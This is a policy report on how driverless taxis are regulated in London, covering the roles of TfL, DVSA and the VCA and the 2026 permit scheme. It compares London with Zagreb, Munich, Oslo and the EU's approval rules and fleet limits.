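California has gone further. Since 1 July 2026 it has required companies to answer a dedicated hotline within 30 seconds and keep their cars out of an area when the emergency services ask. Congressman Kevin Mullin has proposed similar rules for the whole United States, which would give companies two minutes to comply with such a request. These rules would help at a large fire, where crews can close off several streets in advance, but two minutes is a long time for an ambulance stuck behind a stalled car.

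When a power cut puts out the traffic lights, human drivers decide for themselves what to do, and most get through. But robotaxis in a large fleet running the same software may all get stuck at the same moment for the same reason, and each may then need help from the same control room. Uber's 15 cars can't show how London would cope with that, because they are too few to block many streets and each has a driver who can move it.

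## Who decides when the driver may be removed

Two public bodies must agree before a company can remove the safety driver. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) issues the Automated Passenger Services (APS) permit on behalf of the transport secretary, but only if TfL consents. TfL can therefore stop a driverless service from starting, though it would have much less control over one already running.

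### The difference between licensing and consenting

TfL is the licensing authority for minicabs, including Uber's supervised cars, and it can take a licence away.

A driverless service comes under different law. Section 83 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 exempts a car from taxi, minicab and bus licensing while it carries passengers under an APS permit. The car would not legally be a minicab, so TfL would have no licence to revoke. The London Assembly's *Robocabs in London* (2026) explains that TfL is only a "consenting authority" for these services, while DVSA can grant, vary, suspend and withdraw permits.

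London's boroughs have even less say. DVSA must consult the emergency services and the councils whose roads a service would substantially affect, but none of them can block the service.

### From application to permit

The permit scheme opened on 15 May 2026. The Act also allows permits for trials with safety drivers, but DVSA's application page, *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit*, is only for services without them.

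The government published two guides to the process on 31 March. *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) is for councils and transport bodies, and the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) is for companies. In London, an application would go roughly like this:

1. **Early talks.** The company discusses its plan with DVSA, TfL and the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), the government body that approves new vehicles. These talks have no time limit.
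2. **Approval of the car.** The VCA judges whether the car can drive safely and lawfully with nobody controlling or monitoring it. It must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The VCA audits the company, examines its safety case and runs some tests of its own. A successful car goes on the government's list of self-driving vehicles. It also gets an exemption from rules that an empty car would break, such as the one against leaving a vehicle unattended.
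3. **Application for the service.** The company applies to DVSA, which charges no fee during the pilot period. It must show that it is trustworthy, solvent and competent, and explain how it will protect passengers, serve disabled people and handle emergencies. DVSA checks the documents, visits the company's operations and inspects the cars. It can do this while the VCA is still assessing the car.
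4. **Consultation and consent.** DVSA consults the affected councils and emergency services, and asks TfL in writing for its consent. TfL has six weeks to say yes or no, counting from the day of the request.
5. **Decision.** If TfL refuses and gives written reasons, the application is over. If TfL consents, DVSA can still refuse the permit.

If TfL doesn't answer a formal request from DVSA within six weeks, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having consented.

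Each permit must specify the areas, the vehicles, the period and any conditions. The regulations allow permits of up to five years, but the first ones will last about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*. Companies can apply for renewal between six and two months before a permit expires. A company with a 12-month permit would therefore apply six to ten months after it starts, when there would be less than a year of driverless trips to judge.

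The one condition the Act requires in every permit is that the company publish reports on its service, including what it does for older and disabled passengers and how it keeps passengers safe. DVSA can add other conditions, and the Department for Transport expects companies to report collisions, injuries and serious near misses within 24 hours. Companies would also have to monitor their empty mileage. This is some of the data the London Assembly Transport Committee had asked for, but it would go first to the national government, which may share it with councils, researchers or the public.

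If a company breaks its conditions, DVSA can impose civil penalties or restrict, suspend or withdraw the permit. It must notify TfL before imposing such a change and consider what TfL says, but it doesn't need TfL's agreement.

### What TfL can ask for in return for its consent

The Act sets no criteria for consent. The guide for councils suggests some, including local transport policy, the number of cars, the hours of service, and what the cars do between trips. It adds that TfL does not need to assess whether the car can drive itself, because the VCA and DVSA do that.

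If TfL takes the committee's advice and puts safety at the centre of its decision, it might refuse a car that the VCA had just found safe enough for London. The Act provides no specific right of appeal against a refusal, but the company could presumably ask a court to review TfL's reasons.

TfL cannot attach conditions to its consent. Christina Calderato, its director of strategy, told the committee that it would have "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street", Wright reported. She is right about enforcement. If driverless cars kept blocking a bus route, TfL could complain to DVSA, but DVSA would decide what to do.

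TfL has more influence over how large a service becomes than Calderato's remark suggests. If it will accept no more than 50 cars from a company, it can say so during the early talks, and the company can then apply for 50. If the company later wants 100, it must ask DVSA to vary the permit, and *Automated passenger service permits* says TfL would have to consent again. TfL can therefore already limit each company's fleet, provided the permit states a number. It should insist on one, because the Act also allows a permit to specify only "descriptions of vehicle", and a permit for "Ford Mustang Mach-Es" might cover any number.

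A citywide limit would be harder to arrange this way. If TfL wanted no more than 300 robotaxis in London and three companies each asked for 150, it would have to refuse one of them or persuade all three to ask for 100. The company it refused would have a strong reason to go to court.

The consent requirement also covers only passenger services. Andy Lord, TfL's commissioner, has confirmed that companies could seek permission to deliver shopping or food without TfL's approval, according to *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*, a story from the Local Democracy Reporting Service. Driverless delivery vans could therefore become common on London's streets even if TfL refused every robotaxi.

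### What full implementation adds in 2027

The present scheme is a pilot that relies partly on an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. That law provides the list of self-driving vehicles and makes the insurer liable for accidents a car causes while driving itself. The government intends to bring the rest of the 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027.

A full authorisation scheme will then replace the list. For each type of car, an "authorised self-driving entity", probably the software developer or the manufacturer, will have to make sure the car keeps meeting the self-driving standards. A licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" will have to detect and deal with problems on trips with nobody in the driver's seat. In a service like London's, Wayve might take the first role and Uber the second, but one company could hold both.

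Full implementation will also bring new civil penalties for traffic offences by self-driving cars. During the pilot, the police and councils enforce traffic law in the usual way, for example by sending a penalty notice to the car's registered keeper.

Companies will still need an APS permit, but the government expects later permits to deal mainly with matters such as safeguarding, accessibility and punctuality, because authorisation and the operator's licence will cover the safety of the car. This affects the argument over whether TfL should issue the permits.

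### How policymakers responded to the launch

The Irish Times quoted Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, calling the supervised cars "a large milestone for the future of transport in London". In a statement quoted by Business Travel News Europe, she said the government would support investment and skills and that people already working in the sector would continue to play an important role, but she did not say how many of them would still have driving jobs.

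In September, TfL promised to "closely monitor" the cars and to "take immediate action if passenger safety is compromised". It can keep that promise while the cars are minicabs, because it can suspend or revoke their licences. Under an APS permit, it would have to persuade DVSA to act, so the promise may no longer apply once the driver is gone.

Keir Starmer's government had supported the robotaxi industry. Andy Burnham, who replaced him as prime minister that summer, had no stated position on robotaxis at the launch and appears to have announced no policy on them by early December. In October, Wright, citing the Financial Times, wrote that Burnham's team seemed to have been "uneasy" about the pace of the rollout, but this is second-hand evidence about his advisers rather than about him.

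Sadiq Khan, the mayor, had avoided taking sides in June, but by the autumn he was lobbying for TfL to have more powers over automated vehicles, according to a Guardian report of 1 November cited in EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). He raised the possibility of a fleet cap over concerns about congestion, air quality and drivers' livelihoods, but the Guardian gave no number or timetable.

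The Assembly's Transport Committee accepted the supervised trial in August, but not yet a driverless service. Its chair, Caroline Russell, noted that Uber and Wayve had always been clear about starting with a licensed driver at the wheel.

### Whether TfL should issue the permits

The London Assembly Transport Committee wants TfL to have the power to issue and withdraw permits and to limit fleets once the full law takes effect. "Ultimately, we believe that this power should be transferred back to TfL," the committee wrote in October.

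The word "back" is debatable, because TfL has never licensed cars without drivers. If a robotaxi is a minicab without a driver, the government has taken a power away from London, but if it is a new kind of service, the government has kept a new power and given London a veto. Russell takes the first view, and told the Local Democracy Reporting Service that the government appeared to have "stepped in on London's devolved powers". Lord had warned the committee of the same risk in March.

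The best argument for the committee's proposal is that TfL has to manage the consequences. It runs the buses that a stalled robotaxi would delay, and Londoners elect the mayor who oversees it. At present, TfL has to predict before a service starts whether it will cause problems. A licensing authority could let in a small fleet, see what happened, and remove it if necessary. TfL might approve services sooner if it knew it could withdraw its approval later.

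In his June letter to the committee, Connick, a Department for Transport official, set out the government's case for national control. He explained that the present division of powers follows a recommendation of the Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law, which wanted consistent rules and specialist expertise. They also found that existing licences did not suit cars with no driver. For example, a car club rents you a car and a minicab firm drives you somewhere, but a club car that can drive itself to your destination combines the two services.

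TfL agrees with part of this. In October 2025 it told Parliament that existing taxi and minicab law could not manage automated vehicles, according to TaxiPoint's *TfL warns of major regulatory gaps as autonomous vehicle rollout draws closer* (2025). The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the evidence for proposed regulations, recorded that the government had reached a similar conclusion. But this shows only that Britain needed a new kind of permit, which TfL could also issue.

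Consistency is a strong reason for testing the cars nationally. Having every licensing authority in England judge Wayve's software separately would be wasteful, and few could do it well. Consistency is a weaker reason for issuing the permits nationally, especially after 2027, when the permits will deal mainly with the passenger service. Britain won't have a single permit authority for taxi-like services anyway, because the Act gives Scottish and Welsh ministers that job in their own countries.

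The other argument for national control is investment. Simon Lightwood, the roads minister, presented the scheme to Parliament in April as a way to support economic growth (Lightwood (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*). The department projects that the scheme could add billions of pounds to the economy by 2035. The employers' group BusinessLDN argued that a predictable route to market would make London more competitive.

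A company that wants to operate in several cities would prefer to deal with one regulator. But the present scheme doesn't make London very predictable, because TfL has a veto and has not said how it will use it. Clear rules from TfL might reassure investors more than a national permit that depends on TfL's consent. BusinessLDN described the role of the mayor and TfL as "decisive".

TfL would not be a neutral regulator. Robotaxis might take paying passengers from its buses and the Tube, and the mayor is an obvious target for drivers' campaigns. In its petition, the IWGB tells supporters that Khan and Lord "have the power to say no". But the transport secretary isn't neutral either, since her department both promotes and regulates the industry.

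One way to settle the dispute would be to let the VCA keep approving cars and have TfL issue the permits in London. Minicabs already work in a similar way, with national bodies approving new models and TfL licensing individual cars. Parliament would probably have to amend the Act, which gives the transport secretary the power to issue permits in England. The Act allows regulations to pass that power to a traffic commissioner, an official who licenses bus and lorry operators, but it does not mention TfL.

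In June, before Burnham became prime minister, Connick wrote that there were "no plans to change these roles", though the government would keep them under review as services grew. Wright thinks the committee's case should appeal to Burnham because he favours devolution, and Burnham did spend nine years as mayor of Greater Manchester. But nothing public suggests that he has agreed to it.

### Why spring 2026 passed without a driverless service

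According to Kersley, anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL was to blame for the missed target because it had refused to produce the guidelines that companies needed. TfL had published no guidance on how it would decide whether to consent, but the Act does not require it to do so before a company applies. A company that was ready could have applied without guidance, and TfL would have had six weeks to answer once DVSA asked for its consent.

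A sensible company might still have waited, because it would have had to guess what TfL wanted and a refusal would end its application. The missing guidance was a good reason for caution but not a legal barrier. The sources may also have had their own reasons for blaming TfL, which is hard to judge because they are anonymous.

The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 23 April, and they came into force on 15 May. Even if a company had applied that day and DVSA had skipped its checks and written to TfL at once, TfL would have had until 25 June to reply. A service could have started in spring only if TfL had replied much faster than the law required. The government did open the permit scheme in spring, which was the narrower aim in its guidance, but it had led people to expect cars on the road by then.

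The companies may not have been ready either. This spring, Lord told the Assembly that no automated vehicle could meet TfL's requirements for private hire (TaxiPoint, *No autonomous vehicles currently meet TfL taxi and private hire licensing standards*). In late April, *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* (Stonham, 2026) described growing tension between TfL and the government over this. Lord's statement is weak evidence about whether the companies were ready for driverless permits, which replace private hire licences. TfL also licensed Wayve's cars a few months later, with drivers in them.

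Better evidence would come from the VCA, because it approves cars independently of TfL, so a company could have had its car approved while it waited for the guidance. There seems to be no public report that any company in London has done so. If none has, TfL cannot be the only cause of the delay.

Kersley, who spent two weeks interviewing current and former TfL insiders, companies and researchers for The Londoner, also rejects the single explanation. Kersley blames infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology and a Green Party power struggle at City Hall. Only the article's opening is free to read, and it lists these causes without giving evidence for them. Infighting could be consistent with the Financial Times briefings, since it might be why TfL's guidance was late.

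Burnham took office in the summer, so his reported unease cannot explain the missed spring date, though it might have slowed things down afterwards. Shihao Fu of the research firm IDTechEx told the New York Times that politics could affect the speed of deployment "even if the technology is ready", and pointed to the number of drivers whose jobs might be at risk.

The government's late start is the easiest of these explanations to verify, and it is probably enough to explain why London had no driverless service in the spring. It does not explain why there was still none in the autumn. The missing guidance and the companies' own lack of readiness are more plausible causes of the later delay, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

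### The position in early December 2026

TfL appears not to have published its guidance, although TfL sources said in the summer that it would come "shortly". Wright expected the guidance to draw on the committee's recommendations and thought it might also cover where the cars could operate.

No company is publicly known to have applied for a driverless permit in London. On 24 July, techUK wrote of "pilot applications now under consideration", but according to Wright, none had been submitted by mid-October, so techUK may have meant the early talks. DVSA was still inviting applications on its page in late November. A company could have applied since then without announcing it.

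There also seems to be no permit. In its "Vision for London", Waymo says it is "ready to work with London to earn its consent". Analysts cited by the New York Times thought British regulators might not authorise a wider rollout until 2027 or even 2028. If DVSA asked TfL for consent on 5 December, TfL would have until 15 January to reply.

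## Whether Europe is behind on self-driving cars

In a story carried by Newsday, the Associated Press presented Uber's London launch as an example of Europe "taking a more cautious approach on self-driving cabs" than the United States and China, where driverless cars already carry passengers in several cities. It added that many European countries were still testing.

Two weeks later, Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026) gave nearly the opposite impression, reporting that EU regulators were embracing the technology "faster than expected". AP had compared European robotaxis with American and Chinese ones, whereas Euronews compared the EU with expectations, and its examples included Tesla's driver-assistance system and driverless lorries running between Lidl's warehouses. Europe could easily be behind the US and China and still be speeding up.

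"Behind" can also refer to driverless services open to the public, to supervised services and tests, or to laws that permit driverless operation. European countries differ on all three.

### How five countries compare

| | Driverless robotaxis open to the public | Supervised services and tests | Law on driverless operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No | Public service in London since September 2026; tests by Waymo and Baidu | National permits since May 2026, subject to local consent |
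| Croatia | No, but planned for 2027 | Public service in Zagreb since April 2026 | Approvals for tests with passengers |
| Germany | No | Tests in Hamburg; Uber pilot in Munich, reported in November 2026 | Since 2021, in approved areas |
| France | No | No robotaxi trials scheduled as of June 2026 | Since 2022, on approved routes or in approved zones |
| Norway | No | Public transport trials in Oslo since 2019 | A law on trials since 2018 |

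AP is right about driverless services. Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, reported in September that passengers in Zagreb had begun taking the first fully driverless rides anywhere in Europe. Those were test rides, so Europe still had no driverless robotaxi service that anybody could book. (Small driverless shuttles had carried passengers before, on short fixed routes.)

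Europe has far fewer robotaxis than the United States and China. AFP's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026) cited the International Energy Agency's figure of 8,000 robotaxis in those two countries, a number that had more than doubled in 2025. Uber has about 15 supervised cars in London, and the Zagreb operator plans to have 30 in 2027. Together, those 45 cars would be about 0.6% of the American and Chinese total.

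The gap is smaller for supervised services, since Zagreb and London both opened one in 2026. AFP wrote in June that trials would "finally start across Europe", seven years behind schedule, although Oslo had begun its trials in 2019.

Parts of Europe passed laws on self-driving cars early. Germany's 2021 act allows driverless cars in approved areas if someone supervises them remotely. The United States has no equivalent national law, so companies there depend on each state's rules.

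Germany's experience makes it doubtful that regulatory caution explains the whole gap. Its self-driving law had been in force for more than five years when Uber began its pilot in Munich. In London, no company was known to have applied for a driverless permit five months after the scheme opened. A regulator can't delay or reject applications it hasn't received, but companies may not apply because the conditions are hard to meet, so a law passed early can still be cautious.

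### Zagreb

The Zagreb service is the closest European comparison to London's because Uber is involved in both. Verne, a spin-off of the Croatian electric-car maker Rimac, owns and runs the cars, the Chinese company Pony.ai supplies the driving software, and Uber provides some of the customers. The three announced their partnership on 26 March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), and the public could take paid rides less than two weeks later.

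- 8 April: Verne began taking bookings in its own app. Pony.ai (2026), in *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service*, said the cars would run from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. over about 90 square kilometres, including the airport. A trained operator was on board.
- 19 August: Uber added the cars to its app. AsiaOne's *Uber launches autonomous rides in Zagreb, its first in Europe* (2026) reported that customers would request an UberX or Comfort ride and might get a self-driving car, much as in London. A licensed operator was still on board.
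- 10 September: Invited passengers could take test rides with nobody in the driver's seat, on a 22-kilometre route between Verne's headquarters, a business district and the airport.

Accounts differ on who can take the driverless rides. Popa wrote that passengers book them through the Uber app, but *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (Pony.ai, 2026) described them as test rides for invited passengers. *Volan ostaje, vozača nema* (Mrazović, 2026), a report for the Croatian news agency HINA, supports Pony.ai's version. In October the rides were still in a test phase. Verne planned to extend them to more than 100 kilometres of routes, at first for its employees, and to open them to everyone in 2027.

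AP reported at the London launch that Zagreb still required safety drivers. Within a week, that was no longer true for test rides, but it remained true for ordinary customers.

Mrazović took a driverless ride to the airport and found it flawless, with no sudden braking. Like the London previews, this was a demonstration on a route the company had chosen. It is also weak evidence about Wayve's approach, because Verne's cars rely on mapping. Filip Cindrić, Verne's director of operations, told HINA that the system contained "absolutely every" sign, crossing, cycle path and tram line.

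The service is small. Verne told HINA that it had completed more than 5,000 rides since April, or about 27 a day. The cars had covered more than 200,000 kilometres by 10 September, roughly 40 kilometres per ride. Few trips in an area that size could be close to that long. If the average ride was 10 kilometres, the cars had a customer on board for about a quarter of the distance, and the rest was testing or driving between customers. Passengers gave an average rating of 4.7 out of 5, but for most of that period they had to find the service through Verne's own app, so they were probably keener than the average Uber customer.

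Zagreb's first driverless test came just over five months after its first paid ride. At that pace, London would have driverless tests in early February 2027. But Pony.ai had already driven more than 40 million kilometres in China without a driver, and Wayve has no comparable record. Croatia had also approved tests on one route, whereas the British permit is for a passenger service.

### What Zagreb does to London's claim to be first

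Zagreb had a public robotaxi service before London did, if supervised cars count as robotaxis. Paid rides began in Zagreb almost five months earlier, and Uber began offering self-driving cars there 15 days before it did in London.

Wayve claimed only a British first. But Uber had described London as its first *major* robotaxi launch market in Europe, according to Brussels Signal's *Uber opens sign-ups for London robotaxis ahead of launch ‘in months’*. That may still be true, depending on what "major" means, since London has more than ten times as many people as Zagreb.

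If a robotaxi must have an empty driver's seat, London has no claim at all yet, and Zagreb has one only for test rides.

### Oslo and Munich

Ruter, the public transport authority behind Oslo's trials, judges progress differently because it wants self-driving vehicles to bring passengers to trains and buses. It had planned to try Volkswagen's self-driving vans in the suburbs of Groruddalen in 2026, with somebody on board at first. These are still trials, and Norway's 2018 law on self-driving vehicles is about testing them.

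AP's measure, the number of robotaxis on the road, is a poor measure of success for a city that wants fewer cars. It puts Oslo behind Phoenix, but Ruter was never trying to build a fleet of private taxis, and its aim would fail if the vehicles mostly carried people who would otherwise have taken a bus.

Germany has both models. In Hamburg, Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia has been testing shared self-driving vans with safety drivers, and it wants to sell the technology to public transport operators. Uber is bringing its own service to Munich. On 18 November, the German trade magazine Autohaus reported that Uber was starting a pilot project that would turn the city into a "robotaxi laboratory". *Autonomes Fahren in Europa*, an optimistic article in the magazine in October, said two new initiatives were taking self-driving in Europe to a new level.

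The Munich pilot is presumably the one Uber announced in 2025 with Momenta, another Chinese developer. A pilot can start before the public can ride, so Munich was probably at an earlier stage than London in late 2026.

### Why Europe is not one regulator

AP's "Europe" includes Britain, which left the EU in 2020 and makes its own rules. It also includes Norway, which is outside the EU but applies many of its rules on vehicles. Even within the EU, a robotaxi company needs permission from several levels of government. Suppose Verne wanted to take its cars from Zagreb to Munich:

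1. The car needs type approval, which certifies that a model meets the technical rules. These rules are largely common to the whole EU, and a full EU approval from one country's authority is valid in the others.
2. The company needs permission to run the car on public roads without a driver. This is national, so Croatia's approval for tests would not help in Munich. The German authorities would also have to approve the area where the cars would drive.
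3. To charge passengers, it needs a taxi or private hire licence, or whatever the local equivalent is. Cities or districts often issue these.

The driverless rides in Zagreb operated under Croatian rules. Popa said this kind of permission "stops at each national border". American companies face a similar limit at state borders, but permission from California alone opens a market of almost 40 million people, while Croatia has fewer than four million.

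In a paper for transport ministers, the Council of the EU (2026) said talks had shown the need for "closer coordination and harmonisation" of national approaches to permits, approval and operation. On 8 June, 18 of the 27 member states signed a declaration on testing autonomous vehicles across borders (European Commission, *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds*, 2026). They agreed to work on common principles for approval and coordinated permits, in areas such as public transport and freight (Connected Automated Driving, *Member states back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds*, 2026).

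The declaration is not binding, according to Logipedia's *EU Takes Joint Step for Cross-Border Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and it doesn't give any company permission to drive anywhere. AFP oversold it by expecting the EU to "step on the accelerator" that day. Croatia, Germany and France signed it, but nine countries did not, including Spain, Portugal and Denmark.

### The limit of 1,500 cars

Since 2022, the EU has allowed type approval of fully automated vehicles for certain uses, but only in small series. Companies may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year across the EU.

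This limit is less of an obstacle to current plans than it sounds. No European service has close to 1,500 cars yet. Pony.ai and Uber want to deploy more than 2,000 robotaxis in Europe, but they could register 1,500 of one type in the first year and the rest in the second, or use two types. Some of the cars might also go to countries outside the EU, where the limit doesn't apply.

The limit of 1,500 cars a year per type matters more to a manufacturer deciding whether to develop a car for Europe. If adapting a model and getting it approved costs €30 million, that is €20,000 per car over 1,500 cars, but €2,000 over 15,000. At 1,500 a year, a single type would also take more than five years to match the 8,000 robotaxis already in the United States and China combined.

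In 2025 the MEP Pierfrancesco Maran asked the European Commission, which drafts and administers these rules, when the EU would have as many automated vehicles as the United States, then estimated to have 1,000. The European Commission (2025) replied that it would remove the limit for automated valet parking that year and for other uses by 2026.

The EU was late to lift its sales limit on cars with automated valet parking, and by September it had not lifted the limit for the remaining self-driving systems. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) set the technical requirements for cars that park themselves, at no more than 30 km/h. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) added valet parking to the systems that manufacturers may sell in unlimited numbers. The European Parliament and the member states could have blocked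 that change, but it became law in June. Popa reported in September that the limit still applied to robotaxis.

In its March regulation, the Commission wrote that progress since 2022 had made "large-scale deployment of fully automated vehicles possible". The Commission started with valet parking because the technology was ready and existing UN rules on steering and brakes already covered it, at least for cars that a person can also drive. Starting there was cautious but seems reasonable, since a car moving at walking pace in a garage is also much easier to approve than one in city traffic.

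### The UN regulation

A UN regulation on automated driving could eventually reduce the number of separate approvals. The UN Economic Commission for Europe hosts the forum that writes many of the technical rules for cars in both Britain and the EU. Countries that apply one of its regulations generally accept each other's approvals under it. If Britain and the EU both applied one on automated driving, Wayve might be able to use a British approval of its system in Germany, which it can't do today.

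The Commission told Maran that it was working to deliver such a framework by 2026. A UN working group approved a draft in January 2026, and the full forum was due to vote in June. Governments have six months to object before a UN regulation takes effect, so even approval in June could not have helped any company in 2026. The regulation would also cover only the system's technical approval, so Croatia and Germany would still decide where the cars could drive, and Munich would still have its own taxi rules.

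### Who says caution is costing Europe

AFP reported in June 2026 that Clément Beaune, France's high commissioner for planning, had criticised the EU for "lagging behind". The British government fast-tracked trials to position Britain as a leader, according to Brussels Signal. Both made their case before the London launch, so neither could cite it as evidence.

The argument against waiting is that companies improve by driving. A company with thousands of cars collects more data, meets more rare situations and spreads its costs over more trips, so the leaders pull further ahead each year. On this view, if Europe waits, it will end up buying the technology from Waymo, Baidu and Pony.ai.

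The Zagreb launch supports part of this. Europe's first driverless robotaxi rides used software from the Chinese company Pony.ai in a Chinese car, BAIC's Arcfox Alpha T5. But Croatia moved faster than any other European country, so slowness can't explain why the market there went to a foreign company. A permissive regulator attracts whoever has a working product. Opening the roads quickly might even hold back a European industry, because Pony.ai would get established before a European competitor was ready.

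Verne did try to build a European car, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, and drew €89.7 million for it from Croatia's EU-funded recovery plan. Cindrić told HINA that the regulations for such a car do not yet exist. A Croatian agency is now assessing whether Verne met its targets, and the chief executive, Marko Pejković, said the company was willing to repay the whole sum if necessary. He also said the present service had used only private money, more than €150 million so far. The missing regulations helped keep a European car off the road, but there were other reasons too.

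Cindrić said that Verne would not write its own software because all self-driving systems would soon be more or less the same. If he is right, robotaxi software will become a commodity, like tyres, and most of the profit will go to the companies that run the cars and have the customers. Europe would then lose little by buying the software from abroad. But if a few systems stay far ahead of the others, their owners can charge high prices, and Beaune is right to worry. Verne has an interest in Cindrić's view because its business depends on another company's software.

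Caution has not kept investors away from Wayve either. Brussels Signal put the company's value at over $8 billion in June, when Wayve had never run a public service and Britain had only just opened its permit scheme. But the investors it named, Microsoft and Nvidia, are American, and so is Uber, which has backed both Wayve and Verne. European companies can raise money under the present rules, but if they succeed, some of the profit will go to investors outside Europe.

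### Who defends caution

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, has argued against moving faster. In April, its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warned that "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors" in Brussels could soon permit hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across the EU, based on a single country's approval.

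This was about Tesla's driver assistance, which needs an attentive driver, not about robotaxis or London. One of the main risks with driver assistance is that people stop paying attention, which doesn't matter when nobody is supposed to be driving. But the objection to the procedure applies to both. Shared approvals save companies from being tested 27 times, but they also mean that one lenient authority could let an unsafe car into 27 countries. Fragmented approval frustrates robotaxi companies, but it limits the damage from a bad decision.

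Waiting also lets Europe learn from other people's mistakes. Autohaus reported in a headline on 18 November that Waymo was stopping its robotaxi service on American motorways. European regulators can study that decision without having had the cars on their own motorways. They can't learn everything this way, because American results may not hold on European streets, as the London Assembly's Transport Committee argued.

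If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, delaying them means that more people will be injured or killed, though the effect would be small at present fleet sizes. Suppose 1,500 robotaxis, the EU limit for each type of car, each drove 40,000 miles a year, a total of 60 million miles. At the British rate of 380 casualties per billion miles, ordinary cars would injure or kill about 23 people over that distance. If robotaxis had 82% fewer casualties, as techUK's American figure for injury crashes might suggest, a year's delay would lead to about 19 more casualties. If they were twice as dangerous as ordinary cars, it would prevent about 23. The effect would be much larger if robotaxis replaced a large share of traffic.

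Bargaining power is the better reason for cities to be cautious. They can set conditions on data, miles driven without passengers or wheelchair access more easily before a company has thousands of cars and a million customers who would miss the service. London learned this from its court battles over Uber's minicab licence. Oslo has gone furthest in setting its own terms, but it has had to arrange the service itself, and after seven years it is still running trials.

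The London service has so far played little part in the European debate. Brussels Signal suggested in June that success there could lead to a wider rollout across Europe. British approval has no legal force in the EU, so London could influence Munich or Paris only by example, which would require Uber and Wayve to publish how well the cars perform.
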